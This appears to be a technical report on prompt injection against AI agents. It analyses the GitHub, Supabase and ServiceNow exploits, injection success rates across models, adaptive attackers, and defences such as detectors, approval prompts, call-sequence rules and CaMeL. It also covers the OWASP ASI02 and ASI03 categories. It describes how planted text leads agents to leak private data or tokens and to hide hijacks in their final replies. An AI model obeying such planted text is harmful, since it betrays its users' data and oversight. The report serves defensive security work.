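| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

A single injection attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards of their own.

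Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in late 2026, provides figures that don't come from a model developer, and the company keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models were close behind. The rate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model anyone can download, was 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Users of GitHub's or Supabase's server choose their own model, so the same server can be much easier to exploit in one installation than in another.

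Attackers who adapt their text are a harder test. Anthropic tested coding agents with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through repeated trials. Shade had already refined its attacks on the same 40 scenarios with earlier models, and then made 200 attempts per scenario on the new ones. Against Opus 5 in extended-thinking mode, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 7.03% and 23 scenarios.

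The two ways of counting give different impressions of the risk. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

`1 − (1 − p)^k`

With p = 0.0056 and k = 200, this is about 67%, or 27 of the 40 scenarios. The actual number was 13, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of scenarios. An average rate understates the risk for some agents and overstates it for others, and a company can't tell from the average which is true of its own agent.

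Anthropic describes these conditions as deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the agent they target, and repeated attempts, such as 200 strange support tickets from one customer, make detection more likely. But an attacker could test attacks privately by connecting the same public server and model to their own account, then post only the text that worked.

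Results also don't carry over well from one kind of agent to another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 injection attempts in a coding test. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. VentureBeat later compared developers' safety documents and found that OpenAI's published injection results for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, and that Google had published none for Gemini 3.

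The same model can look robust or vulnerable depending on which attacks are used to test it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested systems with several agents and found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks, but they warn that this may reflect the attacks in their benchmark and not general robustness. On the benchmark Anthropic used, attacks against GPT-5.5 succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time.

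Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it more resistant to new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that researchers used two automated tools to collect successful attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and retrained the model on each collection. They then tested each version with new attacks on 40 tasks chosen as known weak spots. The attacks succeeded in up to 19 tasks against the version trained on 7,132 attacks, and in up to 11 against the version trained on 4,282. The researchers think the larger collection contained mostly rewordings of a few tricks.

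Their own method rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. OpenAI also trains an automated attacker to harden its models, and says in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. A high score on those tests therefore no longer distinguishes a strong model from a slightly weaker one.

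### Detectors and warnings

A detector is a separate program, often a smaller model, that looks for attacks while the agent works. It can inspect text before the agent reads it or tool calls before they run. Anthropic does both. Its "probes" flag tool results that resemble planted instructions. In a setting called auto mode, a classifier also blocks dangerous calls, so an attack has to get past the model and both checks.

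In Anthropic's coding test, the probes reduced attackers' success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18% of attempts, and the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 13 to 4. They made little difference for Claude Mythos 5, where the rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%. Auto mode did better in a test of browser agents, with ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode.

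The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts that zero with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Both can be true. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, finding no successes would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of scenarios. The sample also can't include techniques that nobody had tried. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that a commissioned test of auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also found no successful attacks, but that a researcher's targeted attack then worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries.

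A detector can also stop the user's work along with the attack. In one test described by Help Net Security, PromptGuard, which discards any document it flags, blocked slightly more attacks on Qwen3-4B than the researchers' retrained model did, but the agent using it finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time. The harm to the user's work depends on how much the detector removes at once. If it removed only Invariant's issue, the agent could still have fixed the others in pacman, but Supabase's developer would have received no tickets if it discarded the whole result of a database query because one message looked suspicious.

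Supabase's warnings around query results are a milder measure, because they leave the data in place. They resemble *spotlighting*, which marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can recognise its source. Microsoft uses spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Such methods are easy to add because they change only the model's input, but Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that they rely on learned behaviour and can't guarantee anything.

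The wrapper in Supabase's server applies to the whole result, so it doesn't distinguish the message a customer wrote from the ticket status set by the company's own staff. It also doesn't restrict the next query, so a model that disregards the warning has the same access as before. In the public discussion of the exploit, one participant wondered how to explain to a security team that the best available protection was an unenforced instruction to the model.

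### Asking the user

A person who reviews a tool call can compare it with what they asked for, but people stop looking and click through the prompts or select "Always Allow". Milanta and Beurer-Kellner warn of this, as does Supabase, but neither source gives a figure. None of the three demonstrations measured how often people approve a call without reading it, so we can't give a success rate for approval as we can for models.

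The pull request in the GitHub case fitted the task, so an approval prompt at that step could have prevented the leak only if it showed the full proposed text and the user read it. In the Supabase case, the insert did not fit the task, so a careful user would have refused it whatever it contained.

Approval has to come before the action, because the agent's final answer may give no sign of an attack. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition to test whether attackers could hijack an agent without its user noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to trigger the harmful action and make the agent's final reply meet certain conditions, such as concealing what had happened. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model.

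ServiceNow lets administrators set each tool to *supervised* mode, where it waits for a person's approval, or *autonomous* mode, where it runs at once. AppOmni recommends supervised mode for any tool that sends email or creates, changes or deletes records. This requires fewer prompts than supervising every tool, since an agent usually reads much more than it writes, and it places the prompts on the actions through which stolen data would leave.

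A ServiceNow system property, `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override`, can override the approval requirement on individual tools. When it is true, any agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously. If an administrator lets an agent read tickets freely but requires approval for every update, turning the property on lets the agent make updates without approval too. The property is false by default.

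Supervised mode would have interrupted Costello's ticket test at the update to INC0000002. The administrator had asked for that ticket to be categorised, so a change to it might have looked normal. The sign of trouble was the agent's attempt to rewrite the description with text from a different ticket. An approval prompt that named only the record and the operation would not have shown this.

### Rules on the sequence of calls

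A program can check the order of calls without getting tired. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner published a rule for Invariant's Guardrails software that limits an agent to one repository per session. It works on pairs of calls:

```text
block the later call if
    both calls act on a repository, and
    the repository or its owner differs between them
```

The rule runs outside the model, on the traffic between the agent and the server, so planted text can't create an exception to it. It also doesn't depend on recognising an attack. The table shows how the rule applies to the calls in the GitHub demonstration.

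| Call | Repository named in the call | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| List and read the issues | pacman | Allowed |
| Find the user's other repositories | Possibly none | Depends on whether the rule covers the search tool |
| Read a file in a private repository | A private repository | Blocked |
| Open a pull request | pacman | Allowed |

The third call would have failed, so the agent could not have learned the salary or the travel plans from the private files. The second call might have succeeded, because a search across an account may not name any repository for the rule to compare. The agent would then have had the names of private projects such as Jupiter Star, and could have published them in pacman without naming a second repository in any call. To prevent this, the rule would also have to block account-wide searches.

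Milanta and Beurer-Kellner say the rule preserves "full functionality within authorized boundaries", but those boundaries are narrow. In the earlier example of 20 monthly tasks, the rule would block the two that reuse private code in the public project, as would a token for the public repository. It would also block work that poses no risk of publication, such as comparing two private repositories or updating a private library and the private programs that use it. Its advantage over the token is that the user can move to any other project by starting a new session, without changing the credential.

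A narrower rule could block writes to a public repository only after the agent has read a private one. The user could then combine private projects freely. In the GitHub attack, the agent would still read the private files, but the rule would block the pull request. The rule would also apply to the two mixed tasks in the example, but the software could ask the user for approval instead of refusing. The user would see about two prompts a month, each for a specific and unusual event, and would be more likely to read them than if every call triggered a prompt.

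Neither rule transfers directly to Supabase. Limiting each session to one project would have done no more than project scoping. Limiting it to one table would have been too strict, because listing tickets with their messages requires two. A useful rule would have to block access to `integration_tokens` once the agent had read customers' messages. It would also have to interpret SQL, since every query passes through the same tool and the table names appear only in the statement.

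One participant in the Supabase discussion suggested a more general rule. Each time an agent reads something a person wrote, the software would reduce the agent's permissions to those that it and the writer have in common:

`new permissions = current permissions ∩ writer's permissions`

This adds the check that all three cases lacked, `allow(attacker, operation, resource)`. With it, the agent could have opened only what a stranger can open once it had read Invariant's issue. It could still have read pacman's code and proposed a fix, because strangers may do both.

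The rule becomes unworkable when the agent reads text by several people. Suppose it opens messages from customers A and B, and each customer may read only their own. The permissions they share cover neither message, so the agent can no longer work with either. The participant recognised this and suggested separate contexts for different people's data, with tightly filtered communication between them.

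### Separating planning from reading

Another participant in the same discussion proposed using one model context to read the tickets, another to run the SQL, and ordinary code between them to enforce the rules. The participant added that this was impossible in Cursor, which has a single context for everything.

Willison had earlier described such a design as the *Dual LLM pattern*, and Debenedetti and colleagues developed it into CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL, as Peters-Gill and colleagues explain it, has three main parts:

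- **A privileged model** reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program that carries out the request. It never sees what the tools return.
- **A quarantined model** processes untrusted text, for example by summarising it. It cannot call privileged tools.
- **An interpreter** runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks security policies before each tool call.

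For the request that started the Supabase exploit, the program could be very short (the function names here are invented):

```python
tickets = run_sql("select * from support_tickets order by created_at desc limit 10")
show_user(tickets)
```

If the program also fetched the messages, the attacker's text would arrive as part of a value, and the developer would see it. The privileged model wrote the program before the query ran, so the text can't add a second query or an insert.

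The request in the GitHub case is harder to plan because the work depends on what the issues say:

```python
for issue in list_issues("pacman"):
    code = read_files("pacman")
    fix = quarantined_model("Write a fix for this issue", issue, code)
    open_pull_request("pacman", fix)
```

No line of this program opens a private repository, so the leak could not happen. But the planted issue can still influence `fix`, so an attacker might get harmful code into the pull request, and the owner would have to catch it in review. The program is also less flexible than an ordinary coding agent, which can run a test, read the error and decide which file to open next.

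CaMeL's policies control how a permitted plan uses data, and could stop a program from sending private data to anyone not entitled to read it. This matters when the cause of a public bug is in a private library, the case that narrower tokens could not solve. If the user asks the agent to consult that library, the program has to read it, and the interpreter then records that the fix depends on private code. A strict policy would block publication of the fix. The interpreter can't distinguish a harmless correction from a copy of the library, because both depend on the same files, so a person still has to read the text and decide whether to publish it.

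Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS also describes, likewise tracks the flow of information to block injections by fixed rules instead of the model's judgement.

#### Several agents

CaMeL was designed for one agent, and its protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system from an orchestrator, an agent that queries a database and an agent that sends messages, and ran CaMeL in all three. They planted an instruction in the database and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The first two agents followed their programs. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the entire request as its user's instructions. The messaging agent's privileged model read the planted text and added an email sending the applicants' data to an outside address. The researchers call this *boundary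 laundering*, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

They also prove a general version of the result. An agent has *control-flow integrity* if its tool calls follow a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. The proof assumes that users can ask an agent to call a tool and then use the result in another call. Take an agent with a tool that returns untrusted data:

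1. If the agent can call a second agent, some request will make it put the tool's result into the second agent's instructions.
2. If another agent calls it, it can return the result to that caller, which may use it to write the next instruction.

Either way, untrusted data can shape some agent's plan. Under these assumptions, if any tool returns untrusted data, a hierarchy of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity as a whole, even when each agent has it individually.

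Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each request between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's privileged model can read the instruction but not the variables' contents, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it on MultiAgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging, and 949 attacked versions for each model. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

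| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The weakest model, Flash Lite, had a low attack success rate even without CaMeL, but it completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been unable to carry out many of the attacks. Every attack that succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL used boundary laundering.

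The zeros for multi-CaMeL deserve more confidence than a zero for a trained model or a detector, because they follow from how the interpreter handles data, which more persuasive text would not change. However, they cover only attacks on the plan. The researchers ran all their tests without security policies, so the results don't show how well the design protects data that a legitimate plan sends somewhere.

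On AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator delegates professional tasks to four specialised agents, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reduction was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL reduced the share by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for the strongest two. Some of this loss occurs because the privileged model has to plan before seeing any data. It has to write code that handles a tool's output without having seen an example, so every tool first needed an added description of its output format.

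### The controls applied to the three cases

The table gives the likely effect of each control if it had been in place when the agent read the planted text. The entries for sequence rules are based on a rule written for that product.

| Control | GitHub | Supabase | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to resist, 2026 | Would probably ignore the issue | Would probably ignore the message | Depends on the model ServiceNow offers |
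| Detector or warning | Might miss a friendly request | More likely to notice open orders | Protection was on and did not stop the attack |
| Approval before writing | Works if the user reads the pull request | Works if the developer questions the insert | Works if the prompt shows the new description |
| Rule on the sequence of calls | Blocks the private files, perhaps not the project names | Needs a rule on tables | Blocks the second ticket |
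| CaMeL | No private repository in the plan | No query for keys in the plan | No search for another agent in the plan |

The "probably" in the first row is based on tests of other attacks. The best models resist most texts of this kind, but the attacker needs only one that works. The table would look different for a model like Nemotron.

In ServiceNow, a rule could confine a session to the ticket the administrator named. The record-management agent could then update INC0000002 but not read INC0000001. But the rule would also prevent agents from searching past tickets for a solution, a common reason to use them in IT support.

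Running CaMeL in each agent would have been enough to stop the attack in Costello's test, even without the extension for several agents. The categorising agent would have planned its work from the administrator's request, so the ticket could not have prompted it to recruit other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same in a similar setup, where planted text meant to make a database agent open private data failed in all five trials. The attack could have worked if the administrator had asked for a summary of the ticket to be sent to the record-management agent. The second agent could then have followed planted text in the summary as an instruction, unless the system kept instructions and data apart as multi-CaMeL does.

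Users in the three demonstrations had only some of the options in this table. Approval was available in all three, and Invariant offered its session rule to GitHub users when it published the attack. CaMeL requires control over how the application runs its models, which a developer who installs Cursor or Claude Desktop doesn't have. ServiceNow supplies both the agents and the software that connects them, so it could build a separation like CaMeL's into the product, but its customers can only choose among the settings it provides.

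## How OWASP defines tool misuse and identity and privilege abuse

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative (ASI) produced the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Two of the list's categories could cover an agent that a stranger tricks into misusing its user's access. ASI02, *Tool Misuse and Exploitation*, concerns what an agent does with tools it is allowed to use. ASI03, *Identity and Privilege Abuse*, concerns how an agent gets its authority and whose identity it acts under.

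A confused deputy partly fits both descriptions. The volunteers who drafted the two entries disagreed about where it belonged, and OWASP has since classified the GitHub leak twice, with no category in common.

### How OWASP produced the list

OWASP released the list in December 2025. John Sotiropoulos chaired the work and Keren Katz co-led it. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies contributed over more than a year. A review board with members from NIST (the US standards agency), the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated the list. In *Agentic Security*, a set of slides about the list, Sotiropoulos (2026) also mentions a public consultation that included JPMorgan, Airbus and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Some contributors, including Katz at Tenable, work for companies that sell security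 products.

Volunteers drafted the entries in OWASP's public repository on GitHub, where reviewers commented on them line by line. Each draft followed a template with a description, common examples, attack scenarios and prevention steps. The categories overlap, so one case can fall under several.

### ASI02: harmful use of a permitted tool

In *OWASP ASI02*, Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues describe OWASP's published entry on tool misuse. They work for Galileo, which sells software for monitoring and controlling agents. ASI02 concerns agents that misuse legitimate tools because of prompt injection, misalignment, unsafe delegation or ambiguous instructions. The result may be stolen data, manipulated output or a hijacked workflow. The entry covers cases in which the agent "operates within its authorized privileges" but applies a tool in an unsafe or unintended way, for example by deleting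 valuable data. Snyk's training page *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation* describes the category in the same way.

The privileges in question are the agent's, and the person giving the instruction may have far fewer. Bhavsar and colleagues illustrate this with a bank's research agent. An attacker poses as a new relationship manager and asks the agent to copy the holdings of all the richest clients into a shared table. The agent complies because it is allowed to read client data and write to that table, and the attacker then reads the table with ordinary reporting software. The case counts as tool misuse because the agent was entitled to the data and the attacker was not.

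In Sotiropoulos's example for ASI02, a tool accepts plain-language commands such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker supplies text that makes the agent treat valid records as old and delete them. The agent then sends the affected records to an outside address through its email tool or another outbound tool. It has permission for both steps, and Sotiropoulos calls the sequence "in-policy".

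Bhavsar and colleagues count seven attack patterns in the entry. Three of them resemble the exploits described earlier:

- A planted instruction in a document redirects the agent to misuse a legitimate tool.
- The agent queries an internal system and forwards the result to an address the attacker controls.
- The agent chains several calls that are harmless individually but cause harm together.

Another ASI02 pattern is a tool with broader permissions than its task requires, although a reader might expect to find this under a heading that mentions privilege. Two more patterns are tampered tool descriptions and malicious tools with names similar to those of trusted ones. These fit the definition less well because the tool is no longer legitimate, and they overlap with ASI04, OWASP's category for supply-chain vulnerabilities.

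### ASI03: authority that crosses a boundary

In Sotiropoulos's overview of the list, ASI03 covers privilege escalation and impersonation between agents. Weakly limited permissions and delegation allow both, through cached credentials, inherited roles or unintentionally delegated permissions. The overview slide is labelled "Release Candidate", so the final wording may differ. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the published category similarly, as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking inherited credentials or access.

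Under these definitions, ASI03 covers privilege escalation and inherited credentials, while ASI02 covers the harmful use of properly granted permissions. The wording leaves some overlap, because Bhavsar and colleagues' description of ASI02 also mentions privilege escalation as one way that memory and delegation can contribute to misuse.

In Sotiropoulos's example of ASI03, a coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token for managing repository settings. When the assistant hands a task to a less privileged agent that coordinates work, the token leaks to that agent. An attacker sends the coordinating agent a crafted request, and the agent uses the token to make a private repository public or delete it. Sotiropoulos calls the coordinating agent a confused deputy.

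This use of "confused deputy" differs from Hardy's in that nobody meant the second agent to have the token, whereas Tymshare had deliberately given the compiler its licence. A company could prevent this version of the problem by not passing the token to the second agent, even if that agent still obeyed the attacker.

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security vendor's summary, lists three related patterns. In the first, a manager agent gives a worker agent all of its access for a narrow job. In the second, an agent keeps credentials in memory and they are misused in a later session. In the third, which the summary labels "confused deputy", a low-privilege agent relays valid-looking instructions to a more privileged agent. The deputy is the privileged agent, which holds its authority properly but trusts the wrong source.

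| Example | Agent that performs the harmful action | Was it meant to have the authority? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank client data | The research agent | Yes | ASI02 |
| Deleted records | The agent with the clean-up tool | Yes | ASI02 |
| Leaked GitHub token | The less privileged agent | No | ASI03 |
| Relayed instructions | The more privileged agent | Yes | ASI03 |

As the last row shows, ASI03 covers an agent that trusts an agent that has less authority than it does, as well as one that improperly holds a credential. In each ASI03 row, one agent passes another something that should not have been shared or accepted, either a token or an instruction.

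PointGuard AI traces ASI03 to a mismatch between identity systems built for human users and the way agents work. An agent without its own managed identity acts in an "attribution gap", which makes true least privilege impossible. This explanation covers more than the examples above, because the gap also exists when a user deliberately gives a single agent a token, without a handoff or leak.

The word "inherited" leaves the same question open. It might refer to a token that spreads accidentally from one agent to another, or to any authority an agent gets from its user. An agent that works with its user's own token usually falls outside ASI03 on the first reading, but falls within it on the second even if nobody attacks the agent.

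### The dispute during drafting

The boundary was already in dispute when volunteers drafted the entries. Mukherjee and Goodman's first draft of ASI02, *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation .md*, defined the category as an agent's unsafe use of a legitimate, trusted tool. It assigned poisoned, impersonated or malicious tools to ASI04. Its examples included a "Cross-Agent Confused Deputy", in which one agent convinces another to carry out privileged tasks.

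A reviewer thought this was more of an identity problem and belonged in ASI03. One reply defended its place in ASI02 on the grounds that the focus was the choice of the wrong permissions, not their escalation. Another proposed a test for a case in which agent A influences agent B:

1. If A acted as a different principal, for example with a fake token or a forged signature, the case is an identity problem.
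2. If A only persuaded B to do something that B was already authorised to do, the case is tool misuse.
3. If A did both, and the false identity made the misuse possible, identity is the primary cause.

Under this test, the confused deputy belongs in ASI02 because nobody impersonates anyone. The test would also be easy to apply, since an investigator could check whether each credential and signature was genuine. But it ignores where B's authority came from. In Sotiropoulos's example, the second agent uses a real GitHub token that it should never have received, and the attacker only persuades the agent to use it. The attack would therefore count as tool misuse unless the leak itself counted as acting for a different principal.

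The same reviewer assigned the chaining of permitted tools to ASI03. The draft's example was an agent that reads a database, exports the result to a file and emails it to an outside address. The reply said the example would be removed from ASI02. If the two vendors' summaries are accurate, neither example ended up in the category the reviewer chose. PointGuard AI lists the confused deputy between agents under ASI03, and Bhavsar and colleagues list tool chaining under ASI02.

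One reviewer asked whether an email summariser that can also delete and send messages was a new problem or just an ordinary permissions problem. The response was emphatic agreement that it was about permissions, but the example stayed at the top of the list because a model now decides how to use them. When the reviewer marked least privilege in Mukherjee and Goodman's draft as an ASI03 remedy, the response was again a compromise, that ASI02 should keep it and perhaps refer to ASI03.

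The draft of ASI03 put more weight on relations between agents. Kellen Carl revised Ken Huang's initial version when the file was still called "Privilege Compromise". The revision defined the category as exploiting "dynamic trust relationships and delegation chains between autonomous AI agents" to escalate privileges and bypass controls. It covered a form of indirect prompt injection in which a planted instruction travels from agent to agent until one with higher privileges carries it out. It also covered poor handling of secrets, such as leaving keys in an agent's code or letting an attacker trick an agent into revealing its credentials.

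In a review of this draft, Katz asked whether hijacking could come only from third-party tools, since any input to the model might be the source. Carl added a mention of first-party and other "trusted" context. This brought the entry closer to describing an attack through a company's own support tickets, although its main definition still referred to several agents.

The remedies in the two entries differ more clearly than the definitions do. For ASI02, Bhavsar and colleagues list limits on each tool, human confirmation of destructive calls, and an "intent gate", a program that checks the purpose and arguments of a call before it runs. They also list temporary credentials, which overlap with the ASI03 remedies. For ASI03, Carl's draft recommended fetching a credential from secure storage for one specific action, so that the agent never keeps it in memory, and called for human approval whenever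 an agent needed higher privileges. An intent gate can stop an agent from misusing a token it properly holds. Secure storage keeps the token from spreading to other agents, but an agent allowed to fetch it can still misuse it.

### How OWASP classified the GitHub leak

In their launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues match several categories with known cases. They place the "GitHub MCP exploit" under ASI04, where they describe how easily attackers can poison components that agents load while running. For ASI02 they name the coding assistant Amazon Q, in which someone had planted a destructive prompt. They name no case for ASI03 and refer only to leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope.

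The launch post doesn't explain the choice of ASI04, but the ASI04 example in Sotiropoulos's slides from the following month may. In that example, an attacker crafts metadata or parameters so that the output of a GitHub MCP tool for listing repositories or branches suggests further actions. The agent treats the suggestions as guidance and carries them out with its own authorised credentials. This is close to Invariant's demonstration, in which the text came from the body of an issue, although Invariant had explicitly distinguished its attack from tool poisoning.

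OWASP also keeps a public tracker of exploits and incidents involving agents, where the GitHub leak appears as "GitPublic Issue Repo Hijack". In autumn 2025 the tracker listed it under T06 (goal manipulation) and T12 (agent communication poisoning), two codes from an earlier OWASP list of threats, but not under that list's codes for tool misuse or privilege compromise. *Update ASI_Agentic_Exploits_Incidents.md* (almogbhl, 2025), a revision begun on 30 September, replaced the link to Docker's retelling with one to Invariant's post but kept the two codes. The revised table had no row for the Supabase exposure, which General Analysis had demonstrated that summer, and Costello had not yet published the ServiceNow test.

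By mid-2026 the tracker had moved the GitHub case to the new categories. The table compares it with three other cases from the tracker.

| Case | What happened | Categories in the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub leak | Text in a public issue led an agent to leak private repositories | ASI01, ASI02, ASI06, ASI07, ASI08 |
| EchoLeak | An email led Microsoft's Copilot to leak confidential data | ASI01, ASI02, ASI06 |
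| ChatGPT Operator | Text on a web page led OpenAI's agent to open pages behind a login and expose private data | ASI01, ASI02, ASI03, ASI04, ASI06, ASI07, ASI09 |
| Agent-in-the-Middle | A malicious agent advertised itself falsely and intercepted data meant for another | ASI03, ASI06, ASI07, ASI08, ASI10 |

ASI01 is *Agent Goal Hijack*, in which an attacker's text changes the agent's goal. ASI06 covers poisoned memory and context, ASI07 covers insecure communication between agents, and ASI08 covers failures that spread from one agent to others. The GitHub row omits ASI04, the only category the launch post had assigned to the case. It includes ASI07 and ASI08, which concern multiple agents, although Invariant's demonstration used only one. ASI07 may have been carried over from the earlier code T12, which covered a similar subject.

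The tracker doesn't include reasons for individual codes, and its use of ASI03 seems inconsistent. Planted text led an agent to use its user's logged-in sessions in the Operator case and its user's token in the GitHub case, but only the first of these is coded ASI03. EchoLeak isn't coded ASI03 either, although Sotiropoulos notes on a slide about it that Copilot leaked data "using the victim's permissions".

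Some of this may be because outside contributors can propose rows and choose the categories themselves. *ASI Tracker* (ppcvote, 2026), a proposal from May 2026, quotes the tracker's rule that entries must analyse incidents as agentic threats, not only as data leaks or prompt injection. This gives contributors a reason to look for additional agentic categories. One proposed row covers AIXBT, an automated trading agent. An attacker broke into its control panel and queued two fraudulent prompts, and the agent transferred about $106,000 in cryptocurrency. ppcvote chose ASI03 because of the compromised credentials and ASI01 because of the prompts. Here ASI03 covers an intruder gaining access to the control panel, which is different from a case where the token stays with its agent.

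The tracker's codes are therefore better evidence of how volunteers read the categories than of the official boundary between them. A company that searched the tracker for ASI03 would find Operator but miss the GitHub leak.

### The same flaw in CWE and the LLM list

MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses lists the problem under its traditional name in CWE-441, *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*. The entry describes a program that forwards a request without preserving its origin, so the program appears to be the source. CWE-250, the entry on unnecessary privileges, may also apply.

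The closest match to ASI02 is entry CAPEC-212 in CAPEC, a companion catalogue of attack methods. *Functionality Misuse*, CERT CVE's copy of the entry, describes an attacker who uses a legitimate capability of an application for a harmful purpose without altering it. But the entry is written for an attacker who can interact with the application directly, which an indirect injection doesn't require.

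OWASP also publishes a separate Top 10 for applications built on language models, with or without agents. Its closest category is *Excessive Agency*, which CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes as a model having too much permission, autonomy or functionality. Both agentic categories draw on it. Bhavsar and colleagues write that ASI02 extends the remedies for *Excessive Agency* to work that involves several steps and tools, and PointGuard AI calls ASI03 the "agentic evolution" of *Excessive Agency*.

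The 2026 edition of the LLM list moved Excessive Agency from sixth place to third. The first two places went to prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. A leak through a confused deputy could fall under all three, because the planted text is a prompt injection, the agent's broad access is excessive agency, and the stolen data is a disclosure. The list has no separate category for identity, so someone using it wouldn't have to decide whether the agent misused a tool or abused a privilege.

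According to OWASP (2026), the new edition draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion and includes mappings to CWE and the agentic list. Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity and a member of the agentic list's review board, says in the same announcement that expert opinion and incident data matched most clearly on Excessive Agency. He advises companies to limit what "a fooled agent can reach before it acts".

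## How strongly the three exploits support each category

We can compare the facts of the three demonstrations with the two definitions, since OWASP's labels don't determine which category a confused deputy belongs to. The table lists answers to the same four questions for each case. In the last two questions, "alone" means that everything else stays the same, so the model still obeys the planted text.

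| Question | GitHub | Supabase | ServiceNow ticket test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent exceed its user's rights? | No | No | No |
| Did the attacker gain reach they lacked? | Yes, into private repositories | Yes, to the integration tokens | Yes, to INC0000001 |
| Would a narrower credential alone have stopped it? | Yes, a token for pacman only | Yes, a database role for the ticket tables only | Probably not a narrower role, but a permission for one ticket would have |
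| Would a rule on tool calls alone have stopped it? | Yes for the private files, perhaps not for the project names | Yes, if the rule could interpret SQL | Yes, a rule that kept the session to one ticket |

All three agents stayed within their users' rights, although this is less certain for Supabase. A GitHub token can't access anything its owner can't, and ServiceNow's default gives an agent the rights of the person who invoked it. For Supabase, the conclusion depends on the developer having full access to the project, as the owner of a small application normally would. In a larger company, a junior developer might connect the server with a key that gives more access than their own login. The agent would then exceed its user's rights, and the case would look more like Hardy's compiler.

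The attackers gained data, but their own rights on the three platforms didn't change.

For GitHub and Supabase, either remedy would have been enough. The leak needed two conditions at once:

`leak = credential covers the private data AND software permits the calls`

Removing either condition prevents the leak, so a company that chose the category by what would have fixed the problem would choose both ASI03, for the broad credential, and ASI02, for the missing rule on tool calls. In the ServiceNow test, narrowing the credential is much harder than adding the rule, because a role that can read one support ticket can probably read them all. The rule is therefore the more practical fix, which makes the test better evidence for ASI02 than for ASI03.

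### The argument for tool misuse

In all three demonstrations, the services accepted only calls the user was entitled to make, and the attacker received nothing until the agent combined a read with a write. If Invariant's agent had read the private files and stopped, their contents would have stayed in the user's chat window.

This fits the "in policy" sequences that Sotiropoulos describes under ASI02. Microsoft's summary of the list mentions unsafe chaining and manipulated tool outputs. In all three cases the planted text reached the model as tool output, although the attackers changed the data that the tool returned, not the tool itself.

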